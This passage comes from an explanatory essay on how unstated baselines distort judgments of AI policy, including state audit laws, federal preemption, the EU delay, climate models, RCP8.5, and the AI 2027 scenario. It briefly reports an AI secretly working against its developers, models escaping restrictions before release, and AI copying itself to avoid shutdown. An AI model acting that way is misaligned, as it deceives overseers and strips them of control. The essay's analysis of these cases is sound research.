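The promise may also weaken with time. Suppose each of six developers has a 90 percent chance of buying an equivalent audit voluntarily in 2028, 60 percent in 2029 and 30 percent in 2030, as public attention fades. SB 315 adds an average of 0.6, 2.4 and 4.2 audits in those years. Over the three years the law accounts for 7.2 of the 18 audits, but someone who evaluated it after the first year would conclude that it had hardly mattered.

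Another difficulty is that the companies signed the accord nearly three months after Pritzker signed SB 315. They already knew they would need an auditor by 2028, so promising one was a smaller concession. To the extent that SB 315 made them more willing to sign, their "voluntary" audits are an effect of the law and don't belong in its baseline. We don't know how much the law influenced them, and it may not have done so at all, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety incidents that summer gave them other reasons to sign.

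### If a federal law overrides the states

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July that federal law already overrides some of them. Neither the order nor the proposal is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out, so SB 315 stands for now.

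The proposals in Congress would affect Illinois's audits in different ways. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would block state laws for three years. If such a freeze had started in January 2027 and covered audits, Illinois would have lost the audits of 2028 and 2029. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, includes its own independent audits. The act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. But in November Lori Trahan, a Democrat who helped write the act, released an outline of a new version that would let more protective state laws survive.

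If a federal law overrides SB 315, the state law has no further effect, however good or bad the federal audits are. In the example, the federal law then raises failures from 20 to 23. If the federal law leaves stricter state laws in force, SB 315 still prevents 3 failures. If the federal audits are as strict as the Illinois ones, SB 315 adds only a safeguard in case Congress later repeals them. The Illinois law lets companies comply by meeting a federal law with equivalent audits and incident reporting.

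Nobody can be sure which of these futures is the baseline. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give them majorities well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* adds that it's uncertain whether Trump would sign a bill. Suppose the chance of no federal law by 2028 is 60 percent, the chance of one that spares stricter state laws is 25 percent, and the chance of one that overrides them is 15 percent. With voluntary audits in place if there is no federal law, SB 315 prevents an average of

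$$0.6 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 3 + 0.15 \times 0 = 3.15$$

failures a year, about a sixth of the 18 it would prevent if nothing else existed. The average leaves out any influence on Congress. If federal legislators copied the audits from Illinois, those audits would be partly an effect of SB 315 even after the federal law had replaced it.

Estimates of the cost of state laws raise the same issue. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calculated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, while the FRONTIER Act covers only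 developers that train models above $10^{26}$ operations. The Act would therefore leave most state laws in place and could produce only a fraction of any such saving. That fraction would be smaller still if stricter state laws survived.

### The EU's postponement

The EU's AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, lending and policing. Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, when technical standards were late and some countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules.

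The postponement can look like a loss or a saving. The table gives invented figures for the 16 months from August 2026.

| What would have happened without the delay | Compliance costs avoided | Harm the rules would have prevented | Net effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies with the law as enacted | €1.6 billion | €2.0 billion | −€0.4 billion |
| Companies comply partially, without standards or much enforcement | €1.0 billion | €0.6 billion | +€0.4 billion |

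A law that nobody is ready to enforce prevents less harm, but companies still pay for lawyers and consultants. The second baseline is more realistic for a legislator voting in July 2026, who couldn't produce the missing standards in a few days. It should also count money already spent, because the amendment took effect six days before the deadline and careful companies had spent much of the €1.0 billion by then. If they had spent €0.5 billion, the delay saved only the other €0.5 billion and did €0.1 billion more harm than good.

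The realistic baseline is too generous for judging the governments' conduct over the whole period, because they had two years to prepare for enforcement. A government that failed to appoint an authority can't treat that failure as part of the baseline and then take credit for relieving companies of the confusion it caused.

### States that adopt rules at different times

The figures so far have been guesses about the future. Once a rule has been in force for a while, researchers can compare places that have it with places that don't. The simplest method is to subtract the change in a state without the rule from the change in a state with it, as in the earlier comparison between occupations.

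When states adopt a rule at different times, the choice of comparison state can hide the rule's effect. Suppose three states count complaints about AI tools that screen job applicants, and a rule on these tools cuts complaints by 10 in its first year and by 20 in its second.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, rule from 2027 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| State B, rule from 2028 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
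| State C, no rule | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Between 2027 and 2028, complaints fell by 10 in both State B and State A, where the earlier rule was still taking effect. Someone who compares B with A will wrongly conclude that B's rule did nothing. Only the comparison with C gives the right answer. *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) showed that the standard statistical method for such data averages good comparisons with bad ones like this. Comparing each state only with those that have not yet adopted the rule avoids the problem.

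Sometimes no single state is a good match. Researchers can then build a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of places without the rule that behaved like the place of interest before it adopted the rule. If $Y_{1t}$ is the outcome in that place at time $t$, and $Y_{jt}$ is the outcome in comparison place $j$, the estimated effect is

$$Y_{1t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt},$$

where the weights $w_j$ are zero or more and add up to 1.

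In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) estimated the effect of a tobacco law that California's voters passed in 1988. They compared California with a weighted average of other states, which was one third Utah, with smaller shares of Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut. By 2000, annual cigarette sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in this "synthetic California". To see whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeated the calculation for each of the 38 other states in the study, as if it had passed the law. None had a gap after the law as large, relative to its gap before the law, as California's.

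### Anticipation and spillover

Both methods need a period before the rule affects anyone and a place it never affects. AI rules often have neither.

If employers in State B replace their worst tools in 2027 to prepare for the rule, complaints might fall to 95 that year and 90 the next. Comparing 2027 with 2028 would then show an effect of 5 instead of 10. Starting the comparison from the rule's announcement helps, but companies may react to a bill before it passes, or to a law that never takes effect as written. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it with a milder one in May 2026, before the original law's main duties had started. Companies that had prepared for the original law may have changed their products anyway, so it is hard to classify Colorado as a state with or without those duties.

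Utah looks like a cleaner comparison for Illinois because it has no such law, but developers have a reason to prepare for one there too. A Utah bill requiring large developers to produce safety plans and incident reports passed a House committee without dissent before dying in the Senate, and its author plans to bring it back. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House had written to the Senate's majority leader to oppose the bill.

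Spillover across borders can make an estimate too low or too high. Suppose State C's employers belong to national chains that replace their tools everywhere, and complaints there fall from 100 to 94. Comparing State C with State B then gives an effect of 4, although B's rule has prevented 10 complaints in B and 6 more in C. If sellers instead moved their worst tools to State C and complaints there rose to 105, the estimate would be 15. Some services may also withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult, as Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, warned at a December panel.

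Spillover makes comparing states almost useless for judging the audits in SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same advanced models across the country. If an audit makes a model safer, it does so in Indiana as much as in Illinois, so the difference between the two states would be close to zero even if the law prevented a disaster.

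Researchers could instead compare developers, such as those with revenue just above and just below $500 million. But there are too few of them for a precise answer, and a company near the limit might keep its revenue down to avoid crossing it. Audits could provide more useful evidence if auditors chose at random which parts of a framework to examine closely each year. If companies then corrected faults sooner in those parts than in the others, the audits probably caused the difference. This comparison would miss the faults that companies fix everywhere because they don't know where the auditor will look, so it would give a lower bound on the audits' effect.

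### Promises that companies keep

Voluntary commitments are even easier to misjudge, because people tend to check only whether companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration had negotiated from 2023 onwards. The scores were based on the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

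These scores help hold companies to their commitments, but they don't measure what the commitments changed. Suppose one company was already testing its models for dangerous abilities before it signed, and kept doing so. It might score 90 percent with or without the promise, so the promise had no effect. Another company scores 40 percent but would have scored 10 without the promise, so the promise had a large effect even though the company mostly broke it. Companies also choose which promises to sign, and they have a strong incentive to choose those that require only what they already planned to do.

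All 16 companies had signed the pledge, so there was no comparison group of similar companies that hadn't. Estimating the pledge's effect would require at least data on the companies' conduct before they signed, and preferably data on comparable companies that never did. Public disclosure is also an imperfect measure of conduct, because a company that protects its model weights well but keeps the details secret would score badly.

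The same caution applies to the White House accord. Even if all six companies keep their promise to hire an auditor by 31 December, some might have hired one without the accord. Before the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so its effect on them may be small. It could be larger for Nvidia or Meta. We would learn more from a record of what each company let outsiders inspect before and after the accord than from a count of kept promises.

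### Climate policy and the cost of AI

Rules that don't mention AI can also change its effects. Ye, Tol and Wang's *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (August 2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of how economic growth causes warming and how warming damages the economy. In their model, AI increases emissions by using energy and speeding up economic growth. It reduces them by helping other industries save carbon, and it helps people adapt to a warmer climate.

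In the first of two scenarios, AI resembles earlier information technology, and growth in income per person settles at about 2.1 percent a year, compared with 1.8 percent in 2100 without the AI boom. In the second, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1 percent. Under business as usual, the carbon price is $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5 percent a year, reaching only about $43 by 2100. With that policy, the modest AI boom adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 and the large one adds 0.8°C.

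The baseline in Ye and colleagues' model includes some AI. They matched the model to the original DICE forecast by keeping AI's share of investment at its initial level, so they estimate the effect of AI growing beyond that level. To separate AI's benefits from its climate costs, they modeled an ideal world in which AI delivers all its economic benefits but temperatures follow a DICE forecast without the boom. The gain from AI is the difference between this ideal world and DICE. The climate cost is what people lose in moving from the ideal world to one where AI also causes warming.

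| Climate policy | Share of AI's gains lost to climate costs, modest boom | Share lost, large boom |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | about a fifth | about a quarter |
| Warming limited to 2°C | 10.6% | 3.0% |
| Best carbon price | 3.6% | 1.1% |

With the best carbon price, the climate cost of the modest boom falls from 1.59 percent of consumption to 0.28 percent, and that of the large boom falls from 23.2 percent to 1.0 percent. So about four fifths of the cost in the first case, and 96 percent in the second, occurs only because climate policy is weak. This part of the cost arises only when the AI boom and the low carbon price occur together, so it would be wrong to blame either one alone. Adding it to both the cost of AI and the cost of weak policy would count it twice.

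The business-as-usual figures may even include some damage that AI didn't cause. If the temperatures in the ideal world come from a DICE forecast with the best carbon price, moving to business as usual changes the climate policy as well as adding AI's emissions. Weak policy would have caused some of that damage even without an AI boom. The cleaner comparison is between two worlds with the same low carbon price, one with the boom and one without.

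These numbers are rough because the model is deliberately simple, the two growth paths are assumptions, and the results are especially sensitive to how strongly warming damages output. The finding that AI raises emissions seems more robust. To reverse that finding under business as usual, AI would have to cut the economy's carbon intensity by about 28 percent in the modest boom and 90 percent in the large one.

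A company planning a data centre can't set the carbon price, so it should take weak climate policy as given and count all the climate damage its decision would cause. In this model, a government could strengthen the policy without giving up AI. Limiting warming to 2°C raises the best level of AI investment in 2100 from 3.3 to 3.7 percent of output in the modest boom, and from 5.1 to 12.7 percent in the large one, because AI investment yields more when the economy is less damaged.

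## Finding the unstated baseline in a scenario or forecast

Ye and colleagues compared their climate policies with a future they called "business as usual". Somebody has to decide what that future contains, although the phrase sounds neutral, and readers seldom check. Many AI scenarios describe a disaster or a golden age without naming a baseline, so readers supply their own, often the present day. A well-documented mistake in climate research shows how much an unexamined baseline can distort an argument.

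### How a worst case became the default

About fifteen years ago, climate researchers adopted four standard pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the extra heat the gases would trap by then, 8.5 watts per square metre. Its designers assumed about 12 billion people, slow progress in energy technology and roughly five times as much coal use. They meant it as a high-emissions case, but scientists and journalists widely described it as business as usual (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021).

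In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop treating the worst case, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They thought the policies of the time pointed to about 3°C of warming by 2100, whereas RCP8.5 leads to nearly 5°C. To see how the choice of baseline changes an estimate of a policy's benefit, suppose that warming of $T$ degrees costs the world $0.4\,T^2$ percent of its income (an invented rule), and that a new policy would limit warming to 2°C.

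| Baseline | Warming in 2100 | Income lost without the policy | Income lost with it | Benefit of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 5°C | 10.0% | 1.6% | 8.4 points |
| Policies already in place | 3°C | 3.6% | 1.6% | 2.0 points |

With RCP8.5 as the baseline, the harm from warming looks almost three times as large and the benefit of the policy more than four times as large. The policy also looks harder to carry out, because it has to replace coal plants that nobody was going to build. Hausfather and Peters worried that this would make people give up.

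RCP8.5 can be the right comparison. Someone asking what decades of climate policy and cheap solar power have achieved needs to compare the actual world with one that lacked both, which might have burned a lot of coal. But if a government considering a new policy in 2020 had done nothing, earlier policies would still have had their effects and solar power would still have been cheap.

Several scientists defended RCP8.5. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, called it "neither problematic nor misleading". They had argued earlier that it tracks the world's total carbon dioxide emissions. Critics answered that, by the same test, two moderate pathways from a newer set fit near-term emissions much better than that set's most extreme one. Even a good fit up to 2030 would be weak evidence about 2100, because most of the extra coal in RCP8.5 comes after 2030. Mann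 (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, objected that the comment's 3°C was at the bottom of the usually cited range of 3 to 5°C.

A better defence of using RCP8.5 is that warming could release carbon from thawing soils, so moderate emissions could still lead to severe warming. That is a good reason for someone designing a sea wall to study RCP8.5, but it doesn't make the pathway a forecast of what happens without new policies. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but considered the change "not very substantive". He is right that a new name changes little if researchers keep using the same pathway as their baseline. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used the newer set of pathways and judged the likelihood of the most extreme emissions to be low.

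### Five questions for the reader

A reader can look for an unstated baseline by asking five questions.

1. Where do the possible futures separate, and does a decision separate them or something nobody controls?
2. What else differs between them, besides the difference in the title?
3. What has the author held fixed that would probably change?
4. Who reacts to events, and do they react in every branch?
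5. How likely is the branch that serves as the baseline?

Asking the fifth question would have revealed the mistake with RCP8.5. If a text describes only one future, the best clues are words such as "prevent", "accelerate" and "on track", because each implies a comparison. An author who says that a treaty would prevent a disaster must believe that the disaster would happen without it.

### AI 2027

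*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research. By autumn 2027 its staff suspect that their best model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. In the ending where OpenBrain races on, AI kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to slow down, and humans stay in control.

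The scenario branches at the vote, which is a real decision. But the second question is a problem for a reader who takes the endings as an estimate of what slowing down would achieve, because the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, changes much more than the speed between them.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Models in use | Agent-4 and its successors | Older models, then new ones designed for safety |
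| The models' reasoning | People can't read it | In plain English |
| Safety researchers | OpenBrain's own | Several dozen outsiders join, five times the expertise |
| Share of the world's AI computing power | About 20% at the time of the vote | 50%, after the president shuts down five competitors' projects |
| Changes to the AI's goals | Agent-4 wants its successor to share its own goals | The full committee must approve them |

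The slowdown ending also depends on a scientific success that the committee's vote could not guarantee. Within about three months of the vote, researchers find a training method that gives AI the right goals. Progress also barely slows. By February 2028, four months after the vote, OpenBrain has a model that speeds up AI research 200-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The story therefore illustrates the effects of readable reasoning and outside experts more than the effects of slower progress.

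One thing the scenario holds fixed is China's determination to keep up. China doesn't slow down when OpenBrain does, and although it wants a mutual slowdown by December 2027, the two governments don't trust each other enough to agree on one. Someone who thinks China would slow down in response should expect more from the vote than the story suggests.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also used different methods to write the two endings. They wrote the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same point and asked what would most likely keep humans in control. They found this harder because they were aiming for a good outcome from a difficult situation, according to a note by the AI Futures Project.

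Suppose, with invented figures, that humans lose control in 80 percent of futures after a vote to race and in 60 percent after a vote to slow down, so voting to slow down lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. *AI 2027* would then show a typical future after a vote to race, which ends badly, and one of the 40 percent of slowdown futures that end well. A reader who compared only the endings would conclude that voting to slow down removes the whole risk. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't claim this. They say that slowing down is the better choice, but also that they don't recommend the slowdown ending.

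The whole scenario is also less likely than any of its steps. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the story has about an 11 percent chance of happening. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, acknowledges this trade-off between detail and likelihood. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, because specific hypotheses are useful even when a particular one is unlikely. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for such AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

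### What the grading measures

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives about 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, that becomes 49 months, or about May 2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, AI Futures Project expected the jump from automated coding to superintelligence to happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

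The grade itself depends on a baseline. One measure was the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. It grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a graph the team had published, which contained an error.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* can't show which of the scenario's two endings is more realistic, because both share the same history until October 2027. A commenter on the LessWrong copy adds that nobody can yet grade claims about whether a model is aligned. Even if every prediction for 2025 had been correct, we still wouldn't know whether slowing down works. Good scores on AI tests wouldn't settle when superintelligence will arrive, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about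 the arrival date, because one of them thinks the tests are a poor measure of general ability.

The story puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, but the team judged the real lead to be two months at most. If so, a company that slowed down alone would delay frontier AI development by no more than two months, provided its competitors could continue without it. The president's decision to shut down the other projects would then matter even more to the slowdown ending than it does in the story.

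### Scenarios with stated assumptions

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios, which differ in how fast AI advances and how many organisations control it. Each has two endings and a list of "baseline assumptions". These are the conditions under which the scenario unfolds, not a course of events to compare it with, but they make the third question much easier to answer.

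In the Plateau scenario, AI reaches a hard limit as high-quality data runs out, AI agents fail at long tasks, businesses adopt AI gradually, and investors lose interest. At the start of 2027, a company makes one last attempt with a huge training run that finishes mid-year. If the run brings only small gains, the result is a "bright winter" of cheap, useful and fairly harmless AI. If it succeeds, another company releases a similar model for public download, hackers remove its safeguards, and cyberattacks spread.

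The two endings branch on whether a training run works, which nobody can choose. A successful run also contradicts the assumption of a hard ceiling, so the list describes only the ending in which the run fails. Comparing the two endings doesn't show what a ban on downloadable models would achieve. That would require a third ending in which the run succeeds but nobody releases such a model.

The centre's researchers write that there is "no business-as-usual scenario", because even the spread of existing AI would transform work and culture. This is a good argument against a static baseline, but a government considering a ban still needs a dynamic baseline for each scenario, meaning the same future without the ban. Suppose the ban would do a net €10 billion of good in the cyberattack future and a net €2 billion of harm in the bright winter. If those are the only two possibilities, the ban is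 worthwhile if the cyberattack future has more than a 1 in 6 chance.

The centre gives its scenarios no probabilities, calls their placement approximate, and chose them partly to provoke thought. They are useful for testing whether a policy would hold up in very different futures, but anyone who wants a single answer has to supply the probabilities. Evidence since publication helps a little with that. In Plateau, a shortage of investment holds back training by late 2026, whereas Goldman Sachs economists expected about $600 billion of AI investment that year, so the scenario now seems less plausible than it might have in 2025.

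### Normal technology as a rival default

Thomas Larsen and Arvind Narayanan were describing the same world, but they expect very different things to happen by default. Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, said "We're currently on track for this really scary status quo," according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Narayanan, a computer scientist, wrote on slides about society's readiness for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track" (in *AI as Normal Technology*).

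Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state their baseline in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people and organisations in control throughout. They call this the median outcome but decline to put probabilities on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about arms races follows from that default in four steps. Harm comes mainly from using AI, not from developing it. Organisations take years to change how they work, so use spreads slowly. Regulators therefore have time to make careless companies pay for accidents. Once companies bear those costs, they have little reason to race. Narayanan and Kapoor point to robotaxis, where cautious Waymo leads while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit are gone. They think safety helped Waymo succeed, although so few companies can't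 rule out other explanations, such as each company's funding. Between countries, they see no straightforward reason for a race to the bottom, since a country that uses unsafe AI mostly hurts itself.

On the assumptions of *AI 2027*, the first two steps fail because the danger arises inside the company, from an AI that hardly any outsider has used. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are some evidence on this point, because its models escaped their restrictions before release. The escapes did far less damage than the story describes, but they make it harder to treat development as harmless.

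Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis. The strongest arguments for and against a race with China assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't refute them, and a reader who quotes their verdict in that debate has overlooked this exclusion.

Their conclusion about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more and on what restrictions can achieve, rather than on slow adoption. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. They think adversaries, especially states, can match the best models within months. Restricting powerful models would therefore delay them by a few months at most, so Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments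 should concentrate on resilience, such as better-protected hospitals and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

This is an argument about replacement, so it needs the same evidence as a developer's claim that someone else would build its system. If most criminals were years behind the best models instead of months, restrictions would be worth much more. The comparison also has to use the resilience that governments would actually fund, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American governments have neglected it. A good resilience programme may well beat restrictions, but a legislator who expects no such programme can't count its benefits as a reason to reject restrictions. A country could also do both, using the months that restrictions gain to strengthen its defences.

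They were answering an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their default for jobs but not for cyberattacks and biological weapons. His position is coherent because a technology can spread slowly through offices and quickly among criminals, so readers can use different defaults for different questions about AI.

### Four ways the comparison goes wrong

A forecaster may freeze the background, which is the mistake in the earlier shipyard example. Suppose accountants' use of AI would rise from 20 percent of their work today to 60 percent by 2030 with existing models, and to 70 percent with much better ones. The better models then add 10 points, not 50. (These figures are invented, as are the others below unless a source accompanies them.)

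The baseline can also change in the middle of an argument. Suppose forecasters believe that AI already makes research 20 percent faster and will make it 50 percent faster within a year. They later estimate the current speedup at 20 percent, but also learn that the starting figure should have been zero. The speedup hasn't grown from their original starting figure, but it has grown 20 percentage points from the corrected one, which is two thirds of the 30-point gain they expected.

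In the grading of *AI 2027*, the measure of how much AI speeds up AI research scored only 17 percent. In a reply published by Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because the team had changed its mind about the level of the speed-up, not its growth rate. The graders had compared a new estimate for early 2026 with an unrevised one for April 2025. The AI Futures Project says the April 2025 estimate was too high because METR hadn't yet published its trial with software developers. The graders were open about this, but someone who sees only the score could easily conclude that progress had almost stopped.

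Another error is to credit one cause with the effect of several. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the *AI 2027* team, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Suppose we score the present course at 30 out of 100, delay alone at 45, spreading power alone at 40, and both together at 70. Delay adds 15 points by itself and 30 if power also spreads. A reader who attributes the whole 40-point improvement to delay might support a slowdown that leaves all the power with two governments.

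Authors may also let people adapt in only one branch. In Plateau's bright winter, large companies and essential services have strengthened their computer defences, and attacks do limited damage. In the cyberattack ending, hardly anyone listens to warnings until hackers have overwhelmed shops and city governments. The two endings share a history until mid-2027, so companies could plausibly have installed the same defences in both. Part of the difference in damage therefore comes from preparation, not from more capable AI. To isolate the AI's effect, we would have to give both endings the same defences at the start and then let people respond to what they see.

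### Worlds where something happens

The subtlest error is to read a conditional forecast, which estimates how likely an outcome is if some event happens, as a forecast of what that event would cause. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked forecasters how likely an AI catastrophe would be if evaluators first found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. That finding would raise most people's estimates by revealing what AI can do, but it wouldn't cause any of the danger.

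Conditional forecasts can mislead when the condition is a policy. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that advanced AI is inherently dangerous and a 70 percent chance that it is mild. Governments are much more likely to impose a moratorium if it is dangerous, because they will have seen accidents. The moratorium halves the risk in either case.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is mild |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments impose a moratorium | 60% | 5% |
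| Risk of catastrophe with a moratorium | 10% | 0.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe without one | 20% | 1% |

AI is dangerous in 84 percent of the worlds with a moratorium, so the average risk of catastrophe in worlds with a moratorium is about 8.5 percent. It is dangerous in only 15 percent of the worlds without one, where the average risk is about 3.9 percent. An accurate forecaster would therefore say that catastrophe is more than twice as likely if governments impose a moratorium, even though the moratorium halves the risk in every world.

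To estimate the effect, we have to keep the mix of worlds the same on both sides. If $z$ stands for the kind of AI and $m$ for the policy, the risk we want is

$$\sum_z P(z)\,P(\text{catastrophe} \mid m, z),$$

which weights each kind of AI by its overall probability and not by its probability given the policy. With a moratorium everywhere, the risk is $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 0.5$, or 3.35 percent. With none anywhere, it is 6.7 percent.

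Both kinds of forecast are useful. A hospital planner who hears that governments have imposed a moratorium should prepare for the 8.5 percent risk, because danger makes a moratorium more likely. A legislator deciding whether to impose one needs the 3.35 and 6.7 percent figures. Forecasters can provide these by estimating the risk separately for dangerous and mild AI, or by imagining that a coin flip decides whether governments act, which removes any link between the policy and the danger that would normally prompt it.

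### Inevitability as a baseline

Some critics object that calling advanced AI inevitable introduces a hidden baseline. Anyone who accepts the word assumes that AI will arrive whatever people do, and so leaves a future without it out of the comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this assumption as technological determinism.

Forecasters who call superintelligence inevitable can reply that they are making a prediction, and that it is accurate enough for most people. Suppose the chance of superintelligence by 2040 is 95 percent under present policies, 93 percent if Europe bans it, and 40 percent if the United States and China ban it together. A European minister planning schools or pensions would be wise to treat its arrival as nearly certain. An American president who could reach an agreement with China would be wrong to do so, because the forecast depends on what the two countries decide.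 Whether superintelligence is inevitable therefore depends as much on the decision-maker's influence as on the technology. The word "inevitable" also leaves out when and under what conditions superintelligence would arrive, and people who can't prevent it may still be able to delay it or make it safer.

Predicting that an AI race is certain can help cause one, because developers who believe their competitors will go ahead have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they weren't trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope their story doesn't come true. It reached millions of readers, including Vice President Vance, so it might have the opposite effect. If governments slowed AI development because of it, the story's race ending wouldn't happen, but that wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong about what would happen if nobody acted. Forecasters could make such claims easier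 to judge by publishing two probabilities, one for present policies and one for the strongest policy their audience could adopt.
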